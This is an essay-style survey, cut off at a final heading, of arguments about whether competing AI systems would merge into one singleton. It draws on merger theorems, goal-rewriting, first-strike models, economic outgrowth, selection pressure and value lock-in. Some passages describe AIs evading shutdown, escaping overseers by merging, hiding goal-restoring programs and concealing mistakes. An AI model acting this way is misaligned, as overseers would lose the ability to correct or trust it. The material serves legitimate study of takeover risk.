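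Without a merger, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its own guess, which is more than the 2 units it gives up. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess only a 45% chance of being right. It would expect 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units from trying either guess, so it would try neither. Since both AIs can foresee this, neither would agree to merge.

The example works only if the AIs want the contents for different purposes. If they shared a purpose, each would regard the other's dollar as wasted. They would together give up 4 units for an expected gain of 2.7, so each would prefer a merger that stopped both attempts.

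The solution is to avoid averaging the beliefs. A joint agent's plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when the parties share the same beliefs, every such plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed. Critch proved that this is not generally true when the parties have different beliefs.

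*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) give later versions of the proof. According to the theorem, a Pareto-optimal joint agent does two things. It uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party's goals. It also shifts weight towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes, using the rule

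new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the party gave to the observation.

For example, suppose two parties start with equal weights of 0.5. One gives an event a probability of 0.8, the other gives it 0.2, and the event happens. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to 1. If the same thing happened again with the same forecasts, the weights would become about 0.94 and 0.06.

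The proof treats the joint agent as unsure which of two worlds it is in. The first world works as the first party believes, and outcomes there are scored by that party's goals. The second world matches the second party's beliefs and goals in the same way. The parties' starting weights are the initial probabilities of the two worlds. As evidence comes in, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the parties' weights change with them.

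Critch and Russell use the example of a robot dividing a cake to explain why the parties would want this. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split would give each of them 20. If they instead told the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it was red and Bob the whole cake if it was green, each would expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. They are in effect making a bet that both think favors them.

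No fixed weights could produce this result. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot would give it all to Alice if her weight were above two-thirds, give it all to Bob if her weight were below one-third, and split it if her weight were in between. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot would be indifferent between two of these options, but Critch and Russell show that no tie-breaking rule could give both people an expected 27.

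The theorem also solves the problem of the safe. The merged AI could try both combinations and use the contents for the goals of whichever AI had guessed correctly. Each AI would again expect 2.7 units in return for its dollar, so the lock would no longer be a reason to refuse the merger.

The theorem depends on both parties knowing each other's beliefs and still disagreeing after taking them into account. Fearon cites Harsanyi's view that rational agents with the same information should reach the same conclusions, which would leave nothing to bet on. AIs that pooled all their data might therefore disagree much less than people do. But if one made slightly better predictions than the other year after year, it would eventually have almost all the weight.

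A merged singleton could therefore start as a compromise and end up serving one side almost exclusively, without either side breaking the agreement. Both AIs might accept this risk because each would expect its own predictions to be better. Critch and Russell warn that such contracts work only if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled. This is a serious problem for two countries that share an AI but keep their own armies. It would matter much less to AIs that had given up all their assets, since the loser would have no way to back out.

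### Rewriting one's own goals to win allies

An AI might also change its own goals to make itself a more attractive ally. Researchers usually assume that an AI would resist this, because it would judge the new goals by the old ones. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, would expect fewer paperclips if it switched its goal to making thumbtacks. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that this assumption can fail when other powerful agents are present. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

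Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would usually have to hold for an AI to change its own goals. The AI must expect the change to bring better results by the standard of its old goals, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. In their example, a paperclip-maximising AI fears that its programmers will switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, which lets it survive and make more paperclips than it otherwise would have.

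Two AIs could form a coalition in the same way. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser adopt shared goals that weight the two products equally, because each expects the alliance to produce more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation would outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, after two voluntary changes that each looked like an improvement at the time.

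It could have prevented this by agreeing to the first change only with a rule against later changes that would be worse by its original goals. But it would have had an incentive to leave a way back, such as a hidden program to restore its old goals after the alliance had served its purpose. Potential allies would know this and trust its new goals less. After the change, the AI would have to spend resources searching for traps left by its earlier self.

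The ability to rewrite goals could make bargaining harder as well as easier. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly rewrote its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other would probably give it $80. But if both did this, they would get nothing. A values handshake has the same weakness, because both AIs would accept a range of deals, and each would gain by making itself unable to accept the ones less favourable to it.

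According to Miller and colleagues, how much an AI would change its own goals depends on its rivals. An AI that was already far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change them. With a few strong rivals, it would probably make some changes. If many AIs with the same technology were competing for scarce resources, and any that fell slightly behind would die, each would have to give up almost everything it originally cared about. They would end up with nearly the same goals, chosen for their value in influencing other agents. Miller and colleagues note that the AIs might prevent this by agreeing to limit how much they changed their goals, although each would be tempted to cheat.

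Similar goals alone would not make these AIs a singleton, because each could still compete for its own survival. Alien values could also arise without any AI having wanted them at the start, which matters more for the wider scenario.

### Whether real AI systems could do this

The mathematics of merging assumes that each AI has a utility function that others can identify and combine with their own. Critics object that an AI's goals may be scattered through a neural network and hard to separate from everything else it has learned. Dai recognised in 2008 that intelligence might involve more than maximising a function, such as looking for answers to philosophical questions. He suggested that once an AI had satisfied these other goals, it would pursue its remaining goals by maximising a function.

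Defenders of the merger argument have two further replies. AIs with separable goals might outcompete the others because they could merge. And two AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and design a successor whose values were a compromise, much as two companies can agree on a charter without writing down everything they want. The first reply works only if separable goals wouldn't make an AI much less capable, which nobody has shown. The second is more persuasive, but it loses some of the precision that made merging look so easy. If the AIs couldn't state their goals exactly, they would have trouble confirming that the successor had the right ones, and disputes over vague terms could bring back the difficulties that Dai hoped to avoid. Engineers can already combine the parameters of some neural networks, but doing so doesn't enforce an agreement about goals.

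Verification could be difficult even for AIs with well-defined goals. Dai's claim that a new AI is easier to check than an existing one is plausible, because both parties can examine the new one from the start. But they also need to know each other's real goals to agree on terms, and each could gain by misrepresenting its own. A more capable AI might also hide a flaw in the successor that the other could not find. Enforcement could be harder among AIs than among people, since a program that can copy itself to other computers is harder to find and punish than a person.

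The AI researcher Matthew Barnett disputes the idea that AI systems would merge suddenly. He expects the ability to coordinate to improve gradually and to vary between systems, and he points out that current AIs cannot merge into a single agent. If control became concentrated slowly, people would have time to notice and respond. He thinks humans will probably hand over control when AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating, so humans would not face perfectly coordinated AIs while still in charge. He also expects agents with different goals and unequal power to keep finding that they lose less through law and trade than through war.

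Supporters of the merger argument reply that gradual improvement could still end in a single agent. Both sides could be right, because Barnett's objection mainly concerns how much warning people would have and who would be in charge when a merger became possible. It is a much weaker argument that AIs would stay separate for millions of years, because even small savings from merging, and any economies of scale, would add up over that time. The warning would be useful only if people could still stop the process and agreed that they should.

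Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post that raises a problem for efforts to keep AI under human control. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. Dai argues that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that wasn't corrigible or that answered to different people. If the corrigible AI's overseers could still shut down or alter the merged system, the other AI would have no assurance that the agreed goals would last. If they couldn't, the corrigible AI would have escaped their control by merging.

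If merging brings a large advantage, corrigible systems would be at a disadvantage against AIs that are free to merge. Dai also expects that merged AIs wouldn't need laws to keep peace among themselves, which would undermine the hope that the same laws could protect humans. Instead of merging, though, a corrigible AI could keep its human overseers and sign a treaty like the one in the AI Futures Project's second scenario, as long as the other parties could protect themselves if those overseers later changed their minds.

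## Economic and evolutionary models: whether competition ends in one winner

A merger needs every party's consent, but an AI system could become dominant without that consent by running an economy more cheaply than its rivals, disabling them, or growing until they no longer matter. Competition might also never produce a winner and keep favouring whatever spreads fastest, even if nobody wants the result.

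### Why companies stop growing

Large companies can spread the cost of a factory or a research programme over more sales. They also avoid the waste that arises when monopolies buy from each other. Suppose a monopolist makes chips for $10 each and sells them for $30. A robot maker that would gain $20 from one more chip won't buy it, even though the sale could leave the two companies $10 better off in total. A single owner of both businesses would supply the chip at cost.

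Companies still stop growing eventually, because agency costs and other coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. Ten employees form 45 pairs whose interests might conflict, while a hundred form 4,950.

Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that most of this limit would disappear for a company staffed by copies of one AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any mental work a person can). Copies with the same goals could expect honest answers when they asked each other for information. Such a company could grow far larger than any human one, and Dai saw no efficiency reason why one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy.

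This requires less than the voluntary merger he had proposed in 2008, because the copies share their goals from the start and have nothing to negotiate. They also don't need utility functions. They could all be corrigible and obey one person, who would head the resulting singleton.

Carl Shulman had earlier made a similar argument about emulations, which are human minds copied into software. His *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* points out that an operator could save an emulation at its most productive moment and start a fresh copy for each short task. Dai thinks that groups of AGI copies could grow larger than groups of emulations. The emulations best suited to different jobs would come from people with different values, whereas copies of an AGI could probably specialise and still share goals. *What fully automated firms will look like* adds that once a company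 had one top-quality AI engineer, each further copy would cost pennies.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling for human-level AGIs that do what their operators intend. But he pointed out in the comments that sharing information takes effort even when everyone has the same goals. In the large companies where he had worked, disagreeing with the plan was less of a problem than the plan being too big and complicated to understand. Dai replied that a giant company could run its divisions almost as separate firms and intervene only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests hurt companies more than these other problems do. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had remarked that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly.

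The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument against central planning in 1945, that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local, such as which machine is idle today, and no central office can collect it all in time. An economy of AGI copies could avoid some of this problem by letting the copy on the spot decide, since all the copies would serve the same goals.

It is harder to show that an economy would end up this way than to show that it would be efficient. Antimonopoly laws and public fear of concentrated power stand in the way. Dai expects that some countries will put all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete those that refuse. Shah asked what the countries would be competing for, since an inefficient country doesn't vanish as a bankrupt company does. Dai answered that it would lose diplomatic and military power, and eventually any say in how the universe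 turned out. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked likely to overtake theirs, but conceded that this was also a warning against predicting the future from theory.

Even if Dai is right about all this, two countries could each put an AGI in charge of everything they control and still compete with each other. He explains how large one organisation could become, but not how it would get rid of a rival.

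### When the leader can strike first

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein address that problem in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*. They ask whether the arrival of power-seeking AGIs would lead to one survivor or to a multipolar world, in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. In their simplest model there are two AGIs, and the outcome depends on three lengths of time:

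- **Attack time (AT):** how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival.
- **Defence time (DT):** how long the rival needs to build a defence that would stop any attack.
- **Lag time (LT):** how far the rival's development is behind the leader's.

The leader wins outright if AT < LT + DT, where AT is the time it needs to prepare an attack, LT is how far its rival lags behind, and DT is the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the rival is 15 days behind. The defence is ready on day 18, before the attack, so both AGIs survive. If the rival is 60 days behind, its defence would not be ready until day 63, and the leader wins. A rival that can prepare a defence faster than the leader can prepare an attack may therefore still lose because it started late.

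Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use probabilities. The leader is certain to win if defence takes longer than attack, or if the lag is longer than the attack time. In one of their examples, someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days assigns probabilities to the six possible orderings of the three times. The orderings that guarantee a single winner add up to 92%. With an average lag of 15, attack time of 30 and defence time of 3, and modest uncertainty about each, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3%. The model helps identify what to argue about, but it can support almost any forecast.

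Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that both conditions favouring the leader are fairly likely. Part of their case comes from computer security. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. The advantage may shift to the defender when both have enough resources to find nearly all the flaws. Having many AGI projects would shorten the lag, while sudden jumps in capability would lengthen it.

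The time an AGI takes to become capable of attacking or defending doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both. Bostrom argued in 2014 that it does matter, because if progress speeds up near the end, a project six months ahead could reach superintelligence before its rival begins the fast phase. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the pace of development could matter if the chance of a successful attack depended on the two sides' relative capabilities.

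A leader that could win might still decide not to attack. If it values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 40, it should attack only if its chance of success is above one in six. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to 0, the threshold rises to one in two. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker as one way to keep several powers alive.

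More rivals would also make an attack less attractive. An AGI with a 90% chance of defeating any one rival would have only a 35% chance of defeating all ten, if the outcomes were independent. An AGI that didn't know whether it was ahead would also have more reason to defend itself first. Fearon found that private information can cause war, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that the AGIs can't bargain.

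That assumption is doubtful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by arguing that a weaker AGI has no reason to make concessions to a leader that could still attack afterwards. But a completed merger would remove that threat. The model also assumes that every attack either succeeds completely or fails completely. If a damaged AGI could retaliate from hidden copies of itself, the leader might be deterred even when the timing favoured it.

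### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country leading in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But AGI could make growth speed up as an economy gets bigger, because a country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output.

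In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it starts at *Y*<sub>0</sub> and *k* is a constant, its output after time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*).

If each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, two economies of size 60 and 40 that start by growing at 6% and 4% a year will reach 600 and 100 after 15 years, and 6,000 and 118 after 16.5 years. The larger economy's share rises from 60% to 98%. The formula gives infinite output two months later, so it can only describe a phase that ends when growth meets some limit. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

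Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world combined. The United States produces about 25%, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought thinks whichever country leads in AI could plausibly pass half, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A comparable gain relative to other countries would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

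The leader would also need to do without foreign suppliers or negotiate with them from a position of strength. No country can make advanced chips alone today. But if cutting off trade temporarily reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader that had produced more than half of world output would still do so, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss.

The spread of technology across borders is a more serious obstacle. Inventing something is harder than copying it, which is why Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. AGI might speed up the spread. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so competing American AI companies would make money by telling German factories how to build robots. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but a ban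 would make the country poorer in the short run and anger many of the companies and voters the government depends on.

Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, as might a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian states. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter was less worried about leaks, because once AIs did all the sensitive work, no human would know the secrets and foreign governments would have nobody to bribe. The commenter thought even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

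A bloc that outgrew everyone else might then split. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 could band together and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought doubts that this fear would stop a single country from outgrowing the rest, because its government could prevent its citizens from splitting off.

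Space could make a temporary lead permanent. A country might reach 90% of world output through better technology, then lose its lead as others caught up. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, their catching up would no longer matter much. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could seize nearly everything in space or only 60% of it.

Forethought also considers a company with a monopoly on advanced AI. The world has about $400 trillion of factories, machines and other productive capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, possibly before anyone matched its AI. At one doubling a year, roughly Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, this would take nine years. Forethought therefore initially thought the company was unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world.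 It later judged this more plausible because AI might first greatly improve its own software.

These calculations exclude war. A country that saw its share of the world economy heading towards zero would face the commitment problem Fearon described, so it might attack while it still had a chance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate, and rivals would have very little time to decide whether to attack.

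### If the competition never ends

If no one wins, the long-run outcome depends on what competition rewards. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways competition could eliminate what people value while technology keeps advancing. Both involve minds that run as software and can be copied and edited.

In the scenario he calls "mindless outsourcers", these minds buy specialised programs to do more and more of their thinking. The programs work best when they exchange data directly in a standard format, without passing everything through a conscious self, so minds that keep such a self become uncompetitive. Eventually the civilisation is enormously productive but contains no conscious beings.

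In the other scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", conscious beings survive but lose most of what makes life enjoyable. Bostrom suggests that activities such as humour, music and dancing may have evolved partly because they were hard-to-fake displays of health and talent. If a buyer could inspect a mind directly or ask for a certificate of its abilities, these displays would no longer be useful. Beings who spent all their time working would then multiply faster than those who still spent time on such activities.

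Both scenarios assume that keeping the thing at risk is a competitive disadvantage. If efficient intelligence required consciousness, for example, the outsourcers would have no advantage. But under continuous competition, even a small disadvantage could be enough. Suppose two lineages start out the same size, and one grows at 2.0% a year while the other grows at 2.1% because it devotes nothing to leisure. After 10,000 years of continuous compounding, the faster lineage is larger by a factor of *e*<sup>(0.021 − 0.020) × 10,000</sup> = *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. Although the slower one never stopped growing, its share of the total has fallen from half to less than 0.005%.

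Hanson's 1998 model of interstellar colonisation applies the same logic to speed. If one in 100 seeds survives the trip, a colony that grows for 100 years and then launches 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies. In another lineage, each colony launches only 200 seeds after 70 years and founds two. This lineage still multiplies, and it gains 30 years on its rivals in every generation. Later lineages can leave even earlier, until frontier colonies only just replace themselves.

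The same pressure favors seeds that can survive the journey. In one of Hanson's illustrations, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million seeds that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are twice as penetrating again. The result depends on the lack of property rights, on colonists who have varied values and are free to act on them, and on the process running for a very long time after technology stops improving.

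Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection could act on AI systems much sooner. Natural selection needs only variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems vary because many developers build them, developers pass traits on when they copy or train on successful systems, and companies deploy the systems that serve them best. A company that lets its AI act without waiting for human approval may beat a more careful competitor, and an AI that hides its mistakes may look better than one that reports them.

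Hendrycks expects competition to favour AIs that look after their own interests. Animals often cooperate because they are related or can return favours, but AIs would not be related to humans and might eventually need nothing from them. He proposes countermeasures, including designing AIs' motives carefully and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

However, people choose which AI systems to copy, just as they chose which wolves to breed, and dogs evolved to suit humans as a result. This selection could keep AIs useful and friendly as long as people could tell friendly systems from those that only appeared friendly, and rivals didn't pressure them into deploying the less friendly ones. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where those conditions fail, such as in an arms race.

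### Why selection might not erase values

In 2012, Shulman replied to the argument about burning the cosmic commons. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at the same time. The Locusts care only about expanding. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, but they are patient, so they expand almost as fast as they can until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating them.

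Unlike the Locusts' probes, the Eudaimonians' have to carry instructions describing their makers' ultimate goals. But any probe needs so much knowledge about navigation and manufacturing that these extra instructions might take up only a billionth of its memory. Shulman guessed that they might slow it by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. Luck with dust and the spacing of stars would affect their progress far more.

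In an infinite universe, even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. Cosmic expansion prevents that by limiting how far anyone can go. It also lets patient colonists stop burning resources once they near the edge of the reachable universe, where they have nowhere left to send seeds.

A similar limit applies to the two growing lineages. At 2% a year, an economy would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>87</sup> in 10,000 years, which is impossible in an observable universe with only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Growth by a factor of a billion, roughly the step from the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's whole output, would take about 1,000 years. In that time the faster lineage would grow to only 2.8 times the size of the slower one. The gap could reach a factor of 22,000 only if the difference in growth rates persisted after the easy resources were gone, which would mean one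 lineage was taking territory from the other.

Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share of the resources if they initially controlled a large share of the frontier, but added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought that engineers could program self-control into a probe more easily than they could find it in a person, and that error-correcting codes would make harmful mutations far rarer than in living things. His argument depends on whether engineers could make goals survive billions of years of copying.

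The outcome also depends on how easily settled stars can be defended. If a Locust fleet could capture one with little effort, the Eudaimonians would have to keep devoting resources to weapons after the frontier closed, which might leave little for happy lives. Shulman expected the distances between stars to help defenders. The long-range colonists in *Space races* don't travel as fast as possible, so competition within a civilisation might push some of them towards more wasteful strategies.

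Shulman's reply is a strong objection to the idea that competition in space must erase every value except expansion. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom and Hendrycks, because it only works if a patient civilisation already exists and can control its probes. If competition on Earth had already replaced the people who wanted happy lives, none of them would be left to instruct the probes.

### Losing influence without a takeover

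*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence on Earth without any AI having to plot against humanity or win a war. In this scenario, companies and governments replace people with AI one job at a time because AI is cheaper or works better, and each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures spread through human minds. Laws and elections are therefore only part of what protects ordinary people. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies, as some governments do from oil, has less reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them.

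These losses could reinforce one another. AI companies with most of the money could pay for political influence to win favourable rules, and AI-written media could make those rules seem natural. People might see the problem but be unable to stop it, because a company or country that kept humans in charge would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible and count as an existential catastrophe.

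The argument assumes that AI can replace people in almost every role and that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. The second assumption is less certain. Retired people do little paid work, but they remain influential in democracies because they vote and own property. However, their governments still need the cooperation of workers and soldiers, and no society has tested whether voting and property rights would survive if governments no longer needed that cooperation.

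This could produce alien values without a singleton. Several AI-run states and companies might go on competing, and humans could lose control even if none of them controlled everything. One of them might later win, but by then people would already have little influence.

### What it would cost to stop the competition

Bostrom concluded in 2004 that, under some conditions, only a singleton could prevent the evolutionary outcomes he feared. It could tax the fastest-growing lineages, limit copying or subsidise activities that competition would otherwise eliminate. It could also assign ownership of stars before anyone reached them, which would prevent the race in Hanson's model. A treaty among a few powers might be enough if they could detect and punish cheating, but one unrestrained lineage that escaped into space could restart the race.

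The same power would let a singleton suppress anyone who tried to correct its mistakes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several powerful AGIs for this reason. If each AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a single winner would have a 90% chance of being hostile or indifferent. Among a hundred survivors, about ten would share our values and might protect us or form alliances that included us.

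That calculation assumes that the AGIs' values are independent. If all hundred came from similar training methods, they might all share our values or all lack them, and having many AGIs would give little protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that a long war among many AGIs could kill humanity as a bystander. They still tentatively favour a multipolar world, but accept that sufficiently persistent conflict could make it safer to gamble on a single AGI.

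A singleton that enforced only a few background rules, like the machine Bostrom described, might avoid some of this dilemma, because people could still learn from regions that did things differently. But it would have to be stronger than any coalition of those regions to restrain them. If its rules turned out to be wrong, the regions could change them only with its permission.

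## Engineering arguments: whether values can be kept unchanged for billions of years

A singleton that enforced bad rules would do limited harm if its goals were sure to change within a few centuries. Governments, churches and companies have often changed their goals faster than that, so anyone who claims a singleton's values could be permanent needs a reason to expect an AI-run institution to be different. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the most detailed one. It argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that competently pursues almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

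To keep its values unchanged for billions of years, an institution would have to record them exactly, keep acting on them, and survive disasters and enemies. Well-established computer science supports the case for exact record-keeping. Acting on the record would require AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to build. For survival, the researchers assume a dominant institution, meaning one that already has uncontested military and economic power and acts to keep it. They assume AI that can match any given person at any task at no greater cost, but not superintelligence.

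### Storing values without losing detail

Writing preserves values for a long time but leaves out most of the detail. The Bible still influences billions of people, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they think about gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, such as emulations of people or AIs that have learned the views of an institution's founders in depth. If the founders wanted to preserve democracy, an AI could discuss thousands of borderline cases with them, such as whether a parliament chosen by lottery would count. Their successors could later start up the stored mind and ask it about a case the founders never considered.

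A digital mind is a long list of numbers, so engineers can protect it from damage like any other file. The simplest method is to keep several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two fail, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

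With five copies, at least three must fail, and the probability falls to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies cuts it by a factor of nearly 30.

Damage builds up over time, so the institution would have to repair its copies regularly. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. A single copy of a bit would have only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. If the institution kept three copies of each bit and reset them to the majority value every day, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still pick up about two million errors in that time. With five copies, the chance of even one error in the petabyte would be about 0.01%. Existing error-correcting codes can achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage than plain copying.

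Earthquakes and accidents can destroy a whole archive at once, so the institution would keep several archives far apart. If each of five sites had a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day, and the institution replaced a lost archive within a day, the chance of losing all five together in a billion years would be about 0.04%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites would take 25 times as much storage as a single copy. That would be a heavy burden for all data, but the institution could do it for a few crucial files. The institution would also need a working civilisation throughout to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware.

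### Reliable computing with unreliable parts

The stored mind must also run without errors. In 1952 John von Neumann showed that a computer can do this even if its components sometimes fail. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes the main idea as alternating stages of computation with stages of error correction. In a simple version, several pieces of hardware do the same part of a calculation, and only the most common answer goes on to the next part.

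The amount of hardware needed rises slowly because adding hardware reduces the error rate exponentially. If *n* copies of each part reduce the chance of an error per operation to *e*<sup>−*cn*</sup>, where *c* is a constant, a calculation with *w* operations has about *we*<sup>−*cn*</sup> errors. Keeping that number fixed as *w* grows requires *n* to grow only in proportion to log *w*. With the 1% error rate used above, and ignoring errors in the voting itself, a calculation a million times longer would need only about eight more copies of each part. *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (2023) argues that error correction can save resources overall, since it lets designers use cheaper, less reliable components.

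The components still have to be fairly reliable. According to *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018), von Neumann's proof covers three-input majority gates that fail independently with a probability of up to 0.73%. (A majority gate outputs whichever value most of its inputs have.) Later researchers showed that no circuit of three-input gates can compute reliably if the failure rate is above about 21%. Normal hardware is already so reliable that it rarely needs error correction.

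The weak assumption is that the copies fail independently. Suppose that each of five copies has a 1% chance of failing independently, and that a shared flaw also makes all five wrong 0.1% of the time. Independent failures would produce a wrong majority about 0.001% of the time, so the shared flaw would cause about a hundred times as many errors. Adding copies would not reduce the errors caused by the shared flaw.

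Finnveden and colleagues consider it fair to assume that small hardware faults occur independently, but not that larger events do, such as a meteor hitting a computer. Keeping copies far apart protects against a meteor, but not against a bug in software that every site runs or a malicious program that spreads between sites. The researchers acknowledge that some hacks might cause worldwide problems under centralised power but not in a decentralised world. The institution could run different software at different sites, but then it would have to make sure that differently built minds all had the same values.

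### Building loyal AI systems

An exact record of values has no effect unless someone acts on it. Human institutions rely on people who also care about their own survival and status. Finnveden and colleagues think that designers could eventually make AI systems more single-minded than any person, test them in simulated emergencies, and perhaps read their thoughts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that automated armies and bureaucracies would let a leader rule with far fewer human supporters, and that the leader could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from people.

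All of this depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face a relatively easy version. The institution would only have to align human-level systems, and it could spend a very long time studying a single design. It could also ban competing AIs, so its own wouldn't need to be fast or cheap. An imperfect match between the AI's goals and the founders' might also be good enough, since the founders might prefer one slightly inaccurate handover to an AI over a long series of inaccurate handovers to their descendants.

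This argument is partly circular, because the institution has time to solve alignment only if it is already dominant, and it may need loyal AIs to stay dominant. MacAskill offers a way around this, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

To reach escape velocity, the government would also have to keep reducing its risk of losing power in each period, even as the periods doubled in length. It would take 27 such periods to reach a billion years. If the risk stayed at 10% in each, the government's chance of lasting that long would be only about 6%. If the risk started at 10% and halved with every period, the chance would be about 81%.

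Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge if alignment isn't solved in time, but they don't discuss whether those AIs could build stable institutions. This is a serious gap in the case of a singleton with alien values. A misaligned AI could preserve its goals without understanding them by copying itself exactly. But to build a more capable successor with the same goals, it would have to solve the alignment problem too.

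Copying a mind doesn't guarantee a united institution. MacAskill imagines that Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that human goals are partly selfish. Each copy would care about its own happiness, and thousands of them might all want to be the leader. Designers would need to build minds that cared about a shared goal and didn't care which copy achieved it.

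### How learning could change a goal

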